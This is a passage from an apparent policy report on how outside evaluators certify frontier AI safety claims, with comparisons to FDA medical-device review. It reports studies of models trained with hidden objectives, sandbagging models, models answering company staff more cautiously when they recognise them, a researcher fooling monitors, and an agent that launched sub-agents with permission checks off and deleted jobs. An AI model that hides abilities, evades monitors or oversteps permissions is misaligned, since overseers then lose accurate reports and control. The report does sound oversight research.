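Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

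The three disputed that account and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

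An outsider can't easily decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company that gives evaluators access has to control sensitive information, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while trying to help. But whichever account is right, other employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say less.

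OpenAI announced its embedded pilot just over five weeks later. Written rules could reduce the uncertainty by listing what employees may discuss and promising that nobody will lose their job for answering an evaluator's question in good faith. Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator similarly worried about the consequences of reporting pressure from managers.

### What better terms would include

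The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter sets five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Each company embeds several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety.
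4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits or loss of funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including candid private conversations with staff.

The November study would probably have satisfied much of this list, but METR did not have the access of a senior employee. The third condition might not have prevented Anthropic's redactions, because the company could argue that they protected intellectual property and public safety. The AI Evaluator Forum limits the reasons for redaction but not the amount. A stricter rule could let an independent referee decide whether each redaction was necessary. The fourth condition protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them, a gap that the OpenAI dismissals exposed.

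GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, identified seven questions that the designers of an embedded assessment must answer. Companies and evaluators gave quite different answers in 2026.

| Design question | What it settles | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which risks and systems evaluators examine | OpenAI limited METR's first alignment assessment to one training run |
| Information gathering | Whether they read records, interview staff or run tests | METR read records and interviewed staff at Anthropic but did not use unreleased models |
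| Duration | How long they stay | Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI and Apollo has four months |
| Timing | When they examine a model | METR published its judgment of Anthropic's July models in November |
| Terms of engagement | Who pays, and what each side can refuse | Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR accepts no fee |
| Disclosure | What evaluators can publish | Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence |
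| Escalation | Whom they tell about a serious danger | The White House accord has auditors report to a committee of the board |

GovAI recommends that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. It wants developers to start with assessments of how they monitor internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and model alignment. Continuous assessment would make it easier to meet release deadlines and harder for a company to prepare for a visit, as the breast implant maker PIP did when its employees hid industrial gel from inspectors.

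A company could still lie to evaluators who have very good access. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, and only the highest, at which auditors continuously verify the company's conduct, could rule out significant deception.

METR's November study went deeper than most outside reviews, but it relied on Anthropic's records and employees, so it probably belongs in the lower half of that scale. If Anthropic had kept a second set of benchmark results, METR might not have found out. There is no evidence that Anthropic did so, and readers have good reason to take the findings seriously. But a certificate based on this kind of access should state that the evaluator assumed the company's records were complete and genuine.

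## Rechecking a safety judgment when the risk cannot be measured directly

Gujarat's engineering colleges could check an auditor's chimney reading by returning to the same chimney, typically ten days later, and measuring again. Nobody can do this for a judgment that the risk of a catastrophe is low, because no instrument measures that risk. The catastrophe may also be so rare that careful and careless certifiers both go decades without seeing one.

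According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic considered estimates in its August 2026 Risk Report that put the chance of a catastrophe from newly designed biological weapons anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Although the higher estimate is 400 times the lower one, a decade without a catastrophe has a probability of 98% under the higher estimate and 99.995% under the lower, so observing one would hardly help anyone choose between them.

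Anyone who supervises certifiers therefore needs substitutes for a back-check. They can have a second team judge the same evidence, send the certifier a model with a known flaw, pay a team to argue that the condition is not met, or compare the certifier's forecasts with later events.

### Two teams with the same evidence

In a blind second review, two teams receive the same evidence, and each records its verdict before seeing the other's. A reviewer who knows the first verdict may interpret the evidence to support it. If blind teams often disagree, the verdict depends heavily on who is judging, perhaps because the condition is vague.

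The outside reviews of Anthropic's risk judgments have not been blind. For a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic (2025) let METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team read the full text, including passages withheld from the public. Both groups started from a draft that already argued the risk was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to that review before it gained wider access to Anthropic.

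Reviews like these can expose a weak argument, as METR's criticism of the staff survey did, but they are much less likely to reveal that the developer left out a fact. Two blind teams given the same incomplete file would both lack that fact, and their agreement could make the file look more complete than it was.

Impartial teams will sometimes disagree. If two such teams each reach the right verdict in 80% of difficult cases and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 32% of those cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a single disagreement is little reason to suspect either team of bias.

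### Models with a planted flaw

A supervisor who plants a flaw in a model knows what an audit should find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted one for the exercise mentioned earlier, in which four teams looked for a hidden objective (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). They taught a model about errors in the automated systems that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model then exploited other errors that the training had not rewarded.

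The teams did not know the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. The three that succeeded used methods such as provoking odd behaviour, examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data.

Three teams are a small sample, though. If teams with full access succeeded only 37% of the time, all three would still succeed in about one exercise in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 5%). The only model in the exercise had a flaw, so the exercise did not measure false alarms and could not distinguish a certifier that detects flaws from one that rejects every model.

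In a later exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models hid their abilities, and testers could not reliably tell which ones. This is a serious problem for judgments like the one in Anthropic's August report, because the first claim in the company's argument about misalignment is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being caught. Mowshowitz notes that, by Anthropic's own account, many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

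A model may also behave differently for a certifier than for a customer. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they were told they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not.

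Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random sampling doesn't help people anticipate new problems. A certifier probably needs to sample ordinary use to see how a model behaves now, and to use planted flaws to test whether the certifier could recognise a danger that has not yet appeared.

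### A team paid to object

Another approach is to pay people to try to prove the certifier wrong by attacking the safeguards. One successful attack can refute a claim that the safeguards are reliable, but a failed attack is harder to interpret because the attackers may not have been skilled enough.

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties that paid outsiders to find flaws in the filters that block help with biological weapons. It then had an automated attack system try the same eight questions against three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had lasted weeks or months. A certificate based on the bounty results would have overstated how well the filters could resist attack.

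Outside testers may still find weaknesses that a company misses. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards than the company's other methods were.

An attacker can succeed even when the safety judgment is right. In METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort" (METR, 2026). But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This is a good reason to have someone other than the attackers weigh their findings, especially since the law students in Spamann's experiment came to believe the side they had argued for.

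Objections also need an answer before the certificate is issued. Anthropic asked its own Claude Mythos 5 model to review part of the August report and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reported that the model took 24 minutes and began by noting its own conflict of interest, since it was assessing a judgment about Claude models. The model described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it had not had time to address two of the three criticisms more fully. A reviewer would have more influence if it could delay the certificate until its objections were answered.

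### Forecasts that someone can score

A risk rating of "very low" cannot be scored because nobody has said what would count against it. A certifier could instead record probabilities for particular events, such as a 10% chance that outsiders will get past the safeguards within six months. An independent person could later decide which events happened.

A common measure is the Brier score, which for each forecast is

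(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose 30% of the events happen. A certifier that always says 30% will average 0.21, while one that always says 5% will average 0.27. Over many forecasts, a certifier that is habitually too reassuring will therefore tend to have a worse score than one that isn't.

Good scores for forecasting small, frequent incidents don't guarantee good judgment about a catastrophe, which may have different causes. Forecasts also depend on somebody noticing the incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the document of that name, describes a case where nobody was monitoring the agents. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Old instructions led it to start other agents with permission checks turned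 off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Monitoring can miss a lot even when it is running. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's monitor read only 0.2% of one category of internal tool-use traffic. At that rate, an agent would have to make about 350 harmful requests before the monitor had a 50% chance of reading one. A certifier that predicted "no recorded incidents" for such a system would usually be right, even if the system were unsafe.

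Incidents have changed at least one rating. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it again rated the risk from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. In August the company had written that its arguments probably still supported "very low", so this was a cautious revision. But the company gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether it thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

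### How many reviews would expose a poor certifier?

Suppose an accreditor suspects that a certifier wrongly passes 30% of the models that should fail, whereas a good certifier would wrongly pass 10%. The accreditor accepts a 10% chance of misjudging the certifier, whether it is good or bad.

If it tested certifiers with planted flaws, it would need about 25 flawed models and could suspend any certifier that passed five or more of them. Under that rule, it would wrongly suspend a good certifier 9.8% of the time and fail to suspend a poor one 9.0% of the time.

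Paired blind reviews of real models are far less efficient, because nobody knows the right answers. The accreditor can count only the cases in which the certifier passes a model and the second team refuses it. Suppose that one model in five should fail, that the second team wrongly passes 10% of those, and that both wrongly refuse 10% of safe models. If their errors are independent, the chance of such a disagreement is

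(0.2 × a × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1)

where a is the share of unsafe models that the certifier wrongly passes. The first part covers unsafe models that only the second team catches. The second part covers safe models that the second team wrongly refuses. The total is 9.0% for the good certifier and 12.6% for the poor one, so even with the poor certifier, most disagreements come from the second team's own mistakes. Telling those two rates apart takes about 480 paired reviews.

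If the six companies that signed the White House accord each released four major models a year, there would be 24 cases a year.

| Method | Cases needed | Time needed at 24 releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 25 flawed models | Depends only on how fast someone can build them |
| Real models, if the truth later came out | About 125 releases, of which 25 should fail | About 5 years |
| Paired blind reviews of real models | About 480 releases | 20 years |

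Even these times assume that one certifier judges every release. If three certifiers split the work equally, assessing each certifier would take three times as long.

The accreditor could get more cases by having both teams judge each claim in a safety report separately. With 20 claims per report, 24 releases would produce 480 pairs of verdicts in one year. However, claims in the same report rely on much of the same evidence. If the correlation between them were 0.2, 20 claims would carry about as much information as four independent cases (20/(1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 4.2). The test would then take about five years, and the certifier's staff and methods might have changed completely by then.

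Paired reviews are therefore a poor way to grade a certifier, but they can still help with a particular release. A disagreement between the two reviews is a reason to have a third team look at the evidence before anyone relies on the certificate.

### Eleven months without a filter

A certificate can be false because a safeguard isn't running where everyone assumes it is. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4, including classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms contractors used to test and rate Anthropic's models.

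The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet these people, and later concluded that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat model. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the problem could not appear in the usual safety logs.

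When Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report, the gap had already existed for about nine months. The company had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so a second team working from that report would have had no reason to ask about them. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

To look for harm, Anthropic had to search the conversations themselves, using Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the contractors. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

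The sample of 30 is the weakest part of this check. Anthropic acknowledged that a vendor could probably have hired an attacker, and that a job testing dangerous requests would have given the attacker the necessary access. If five of the 378 transcripts had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time. Staff could have read all 378 in a few days.

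Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short and building a weapon would take sustained help. Mowshowitz agrees that long exchanges are riskier, but thinks a single answer could matter to someone stuck on one problem. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery meant an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

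That April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### When a certificate should expire

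A certificate describes a particular model with particular safeguards at a particular time. METR dated its spring 2026 assessment of four companies to the period from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic's August report covered the situation up to 15 July, a month before publication, and did not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after that cutoff.

In February, Anthropic said it expected to publish a new Risk Report every three to six months. A fixed interval makes the company look again even if nothing seems to have changed. But a new model can arrive the day after a report, so a certificate should also expire after events such as a new model, a change to the safeguards, a new group of users or a serious incident.

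A developer can try to avoid constantly renewing a safety judgment by writing one that covers later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic extended its conclusion to future models within a specified scope. This saves work when a new model is nearly the same as the old one. But deciding whether a new model falls within the scope is itself a safety judgment, and the developer benefits from deciding that it does.

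The standard can also change. Anthropic put three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August the company acknowledged that its models might significantly help relevant attackers, but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Certifiers should therefore state which version a certificate applies to, and when the wording changes, they should do a new review under both versions.

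Renewal is harder when the evidence takes a long time to gather. MCNAIR, an outside group that used public evidence to reassess Anthropic's judgment of Claude Mythos 5.1, found that the judgment relied mostly on evaluations by people. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for the novel-weapons threshold dated from May 2026. A company in a hurry will be tempted to reuse old results or skip the human studies. Anthropic, for example, did not study how much Opus 5 helped people because it ran out of time.

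Simple checks of whether safeguards are running can happen much more often. If a filter can fail at any time and someone tests it every six months, a failure will go unnoticed for three months on average. With monthly tests, the average is about two weeks. The contractor platforms handled about 12 million exchanges a month, so monthly testing would have reduced the expected number of unfiltered exchanges from 133 million to about 6 million.

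A tester could use every route to the model, including contractors' accounts, to send a harmless request designed to trigger the filter. This is a true back-check because it measures the safeguard directly. In May 2025, it would have revealed the gap on the first day.

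## Government review: evidence from medical devices and factory inspections

A government reviewer doesn't lose a customer by refusing a product, so it avoids the pressure that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat and device certification in Europe. Public reviewers can still ask the wrong question, miss important facts or face other pressures. Medical devices offer a useful test because a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether manufacturers may sell them in the United States, while private notified bodies have certified many of the same products in Europe.

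### Two routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, usually need no review. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, typically need 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Laboratory tests and a description of the device are often enough. Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, normally need premarket approval. The manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which requires a clinical trial.

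Nearly all the devices that the FDA reviews take the easier route, called 510(k). *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agency cleared 28,246 devices through 510(k) between 2008 and 2017 and approved 310 through the stricter route.

The FDA turns down some applications for both 510(k) clearance and premarket approval. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (2012), a systematic review, cites a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report covering 2003 to 2007. The FDA cleared 90% of 13,199 submissions for class I and II devices through 510(k) in that period and approved 78% of 217 original applications for premarket approval. It also reviewed 342 submissions for class III devices through 510(k) and cleared 228. GAO concluded that the FDA should either move such devices to a lower class or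 require premarket approval.

### Strict answers to a weak question

A reviewer can apply the 510(k) test correctly and still clear a poor device, because the test compares the device with its predicate rather than with a fixed standard of safety. If each new version of an implant is 3% weaker than the one before, the tenth new version will have about 74% of the original's strength (0.97¹⁰), even if every reviewer was right that the latest change was small.

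The first device in a chain of clearances may never have been reviewed, because manufacturers can base a clearance on a device that was on sale before 1976, when Congress gave the FDA the power to review devices. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of meshes that surgeons implant to support weak tissue. One mesh from before 1976 had 183 cleared descendants. The study found 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each, and none of the 11 had any clinical data in the FDA's public records. The agency may hold confidential evidence on some of them, but patients and surgeons cannot see it.

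A rule that allowed any AI model about as safe as one already on sale would have the same weakness. Grok 4.1 was six percentage points more dishonest than Grok 4 on the honesty test xAI chose, and a few more increases of that size would produce a much more dishonest model.

Premarket approval has a similar gap. Manufacturers can modify an approved device by filing a supplement, often with little or no new clinical data. Dubin and colleagues cite studies in which the median number of supplements per device ranged from 6.5 to 50. *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests* (Schmitt, 2023) reported that supplements were associated with a roughly 30% higher risk of recall.

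### Devices based on recalled ones

The law lets manufacturers use a recalled device as a predicate. Class I recalls, the FDA's most serious category, are for products that could well cause serious injury or death. (Device classes run the other way, with class I the lowest risk.) *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 cleared devices with class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. It identified the predicates of 127, and 56 of those devices (44%) had a predicate with its own class I recall.

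The researchers also found that 104 of the 156 devices had served as predicates for a total of 265 newer devices. Devices based on a predicate with a class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have such a recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

This does not prove that the FDA could have prevented the later recalls by banning those predicates. A manufacturer might have fixed the original fault, and two devices that do the same dangerous job may fail for unrelated reasons. Class I recalls are also rare among cleared devices. Dubin and colleagues put the chance at 0.9% over nine years, and 6.4 times that is only about 6%.

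A larger study suggests that a ban on the worst predicates would affect few products. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) analysed 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 4,007 had a class I or class II recall (class II covers temporary or reversible harm). Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have a recall, but only about 280 devices (0.8%) were in this group. Even if the bad predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for only about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices. Fixing the 510(k) route would therefore take more than a ban, and would probably mean asking for direct evidence of safety more often.

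### Why recall counts mislead

Zuckerman and colleagues, in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011), found 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 for hazards that could cause serious health problems or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the recalled devices (71%) through 510(k) and approved 21 (19%) through premarket approval, while 8 were exempt from review. These counts alone don't establish that 510(k) is worse at keeping dangerous devices off the market.

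They leave out how many devices took each route. Dubin and colleagues included those numbers and followed each device for two to twelve years.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

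Adjusted for time on the market, the recall rate for devices with premarket approval was 2.7 times that of devices given a less strict review, and the rate of class I recalls was 7.3 times as high. The FDA reserves premarket approval for the most dangerous devices, so these figures do not show that the stricter review works worse. A faulty pacemaker is more likely to kill someone than a faulty wheelchair, however carefully a reviewer examined both. The FDA also tends to watch approved devices more closely after they go on sale, so it may find more of their faults.

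A better comparison would be between similar devices that took different routes. Of the 80 recalled devices that Zuckerman and colleagues traced to 510(k), 13 were class III devices, which should normally need premarket approval. The researchers suggested that a stricter review might have revealed the risks sooner, but the small trials that manufacturers usually run could also have missed them.

Strict review misses a lot. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices given premarket approval from 2014 to 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 35% of them had a serious recall by July 2025. About 72% of the recalls had causes that predated the device's sale, such as design faults. The main trials followed patients for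 a median of six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval.

Better trials might have helped with the most serious faults. A third of the devices tested without a comparison group had a class I recall, compared with 6% of those tested against a group of patients treated at the same time. Most other features that the FDA could see before approval did not predict recalls. Reviewers therefore need to monitor products after approving them and have the power to act on what they find. GAO reported that the FDA cannot make manufacturers follow its recommendations on how to carry out certain recalls.

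### Public reviewers and private certifiers compared

In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) made the most direct comparison between the American and European systems. They identified 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that gained European approval between 2005 and 2010, then searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

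Of the 232 devices that Europe approved first, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) that the United States approved first. After adjustment for time, device type, regulatory route and company size, devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true difference could be modest or very large. For recalls alone, the ratio was 4.6, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

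The comparison cannot isolate the effect of having a public reviewer, because the two systems also applied different standards. European certifiers checked that a device performed as its maker intended and was likely to be safe, while the FDA also required trial evidence that high-risk devices were effective. A private certifier that required the same trials might have caught many of the same faults.

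Manufacturers often launched in Europe earlier in a product's development, when it was more likely to have undiscovered faults. The FDA had not approved 103 of the 232 devices in the European group by the end of the study. Some of their makers may have seen problems in Europe and given up on the American market, which would also make the European group look worse. The researchers adjusted for devices sold only in Europe, but they could not adjust for everything a manufacturer knew when it decided where to launch.

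The study is still evidence for the American system as a whole. It fits with the breast implant and fake hip cases, in which European certifiers missed a fraud or accepted a dangerous design. It is much weaker evidence that government employees judge better than private ones when both have the same rules and information. The approvals also predate Europe's 2017 reforms.

### Private reviewers, with the government deciding

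The United States also has a mixed arrangement. Since a pilot began in 1996, manufacturers of eligible lower-risk devices have been able to hire an outside organisation accredited by the FDA to review their 510(k) files. The reviewer asks the manufacturer to fix any problems and sends the FDA a recommendation. The FDA can ask for more information before making the final decision. As in Europe, the manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, but the reviewer cannot clear the device.

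The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) shows how this has worked since October 2022. The US fiscal year begins in October, so the last column covers six months.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files accepted | 77 | 68 | 67 | 43 |
| Files with an outcome | 77 | 67 | 61 | 28 |
| Outside reviewer recommended clearance | 77 | 67 | 61 | 28 |
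| FDA cleared the device | 64 | 60 | 51 | 28 |
| FDA refused | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Withdrawn, deleted or other | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The outside reviewers recommended clearance in all 233 cases, perhaps partly because a manufacturer whose device is failing can repair the file or give up before the reviewer sends anything to the FDA. The FDA's own decisions are better evidence of quality. It refused 9 of the 212 devices on which it ruled, or about 4%, and made 64 requests for more information. Without the FDA's power to refuse, those nine devices could have gone on sale, though the FDA may have been too strict about some of them.

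Few manufacturers use the scheme. The FDA cleared 48,376 devices through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023, according to figures in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026). That is about 3,000 a year, of which about 60, or 2%, pass through outside reviewers. Nine organisations appear in the FDA's report, but two handled 244 of the 255 files. In the three full years, the whole process took about five months on average, including about one month for the FDA's own review.

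One reason for the low uptake may be that the FDA used to repeat much of the work. In 2018 the FDA published a plan to end routine re-review, with a goal of no re-review for 85% of these files by 2021 (FDAnews, *FDA to Rely More on 510(k) Reviews Conducted by Third Parties*, 2018). Hunt took the plan as an admission that the programme had been "less than effective" (*If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Try Again*, 2018). In November 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on what it expects on quality, consistency and preventing conflicts of interest (C&M Health Law, *FDA Releases Final Guidance on 510(k) Third Party Review Program*, 2025).

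The FDA's 2026 report does not give the share of files that it re-reviewed, so readers cannot tell whether the agency met its goal. Outside reviewers save the FDA no work if it repeats every review, but if it repeats none, a manufacturer can gain by choosing a lenient reviewer. For a large programme, a reasonable compromise would be to repeat a random 20% in full, the rate of back-checks in Gujarat's pollution audits. But with about 70 files a year, the FDA would repeat only 14 reviews, and if 4% of files deserved refusal, it would find one such file about every two years.

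The report also omits later recalls, which would show whether devices that went through outside reviewers turned out worse. Even a careful study of this would take years. Around 11% of cleared devices are recalled, and a study would need about 280 devices to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate one and a half times as high. The programme takes nearly five years to clear that many, and the researchers would then have to wait for faults to appear.

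### Fees, deadlines and later jobs

Manufacturers pay for much of the FDA's review work through fees. Unlike a private certifier's client, a manufacturer owes the same fee whatever the FDA decides and has no rival agency to try instead, so a single company gains little influence by paying. The industry as a whole gains more, because the FDA negotiates its performance goals, which largely concern speed, with manufacturers before Congress renews the fees every five years. The money can also improve safety. Dubin and colleagues noted that it often supports factory inspections and other monitoring, which may uncover more faults.

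Deadlines affect when reviewers decide. By law, the FDA has 30 days to rule on a file from an outside reviewer, not counting time spent waiting for answers. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the median decision took 27 days and the 75th percentile was 30, so about a quarter of decisions came in the last few days. That pattern alone does not mean anyone approved a bad device to save time.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) looked for such harm. The FDA had reviewed new drugs to deadlines since 1992, when Congress introduced industry fees for the reviews. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff argued that errors in the data had produced the result. The researchers made corrections and stood by their main conclusion. Safety withdrawals are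 rare, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other can change the estimate considerably. The finding is a reason to worry about deadlines, but it doesn't reliably measure how much harm they do.

Faster programmes for devices raise the same concern. High-risk devices with priority review had more recalls than those with standard review, and their serious recalls came sooner after they reached the market, according to Healio's *Certain medical devices with FDA priority review have higher recall rates* (2020). However, the FDA gives priority to new technology, which may fail more often however long the review takes. Of 160 devices in a separate "breakthrough" programme, 17 had been recalled by mid-2025, including one in a Class I recall, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026). That is close to the rate for ordinary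 cleared devices, but many of the breakthrough devices had been on sale for less time.

The prospect of an industry job may also influence reviewers. In a 2016 study of the FDA's cancer and blood drug reviewers, Bien and Prasad found that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency later worked or consulted for the drug industry. A reviewer who hopes to join a company may go easy on it, but she could also try to impress it by being demanding, since companies want people who know how to satisfy a strict reviewer. The study did not examine whether those who left had made more lenient decisions. Outside evaluators face the same temptation. For example, a METR team member was offered a job during METR's study of Anthropic.

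### The cost of saying no

Public reviewers can also be biased towards refusal. If the FDA approves a dangerous implant, journalists can interview the victims and Congress can ask who signed the approval. Patients usually never find out that they would have benefited from an implant the FDA delayed. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for another study.

The earlier calculation for false certificates also works for wrongful refusals. Suppose an AI model's true risk is 8 dangerous requests per 1,000 and the limit is 10, so the model should pass. If risk estimates have a standard deviation of 2, an impartial judge wrongly refuses it 16% of the time, and a judge who treats every estimate as 2 higher than it is does so 50% of the time. This bias causes no false certificates, but it keeps a useful product from users and gives the developer a good reason to complain.

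TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, in Hwang and colleagues' sample, American approval usually came one month after European approval for devices that took the 510(k) route, and 36.3 months after for devices that needed a new premarket approval. Supporters of the European system argue that patients can suffer while they wait. But nobody may know whether a device helps until the trials are complete, and Hwang pointed to research suggesting that European doctors made little use of new devices before trial results came out. If so, American patients lose less from the wait than the approval dates suggest.

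A simple calculation shows how much the length of the delay matters. Suppose a review either stops a harmful device or delays a good one. It saves more than it costs when

p × H > (1 − p) × B × D

where p is the chance that the device is harmful and the review stops it, H is the harm avoided, B is the yearly benefit of a good device and D is the delay in years. If p is 10% and a good device would save 100 lives a year, a three-year delay is worthwhile only if a harmful device would kill more than 2,700 people. With a one-month delay, the figure falls to 75.

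A ten-week review of the hypothetical AI model that earns $20 million a week would cost $200 million in sales. This is only a rough measure of what society loses from the delay, since customers could use an older model in the meantime. If the review has a 1% chance of stopping a dangerous release, it breaks even if that release would have done about $20 billion of damage. A catastrophe could easily do that much damage but a minor fault would not, so a long review makes sense only for the most serious risks.

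### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA already reviews some AI products, including software that reads medical scans. Nearly all take the 510(k) route, which doesn't require manufacturers to test them on patients in advance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 of the recalls.

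The overall recall rate is lower for AI devices than for cleared devices in general, but many of the AI devices were new and had had less time to fail. About 43% of their recalls occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. A realistic test could often have found faults that appear so soon.

Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. Validation could mean a trial or a test on existing patient data. Makers that validate their products may be more careful in other ways, so the testing might not explain the whole difference. The study also relied on public summaries, and companies may have run tests that they did not report.

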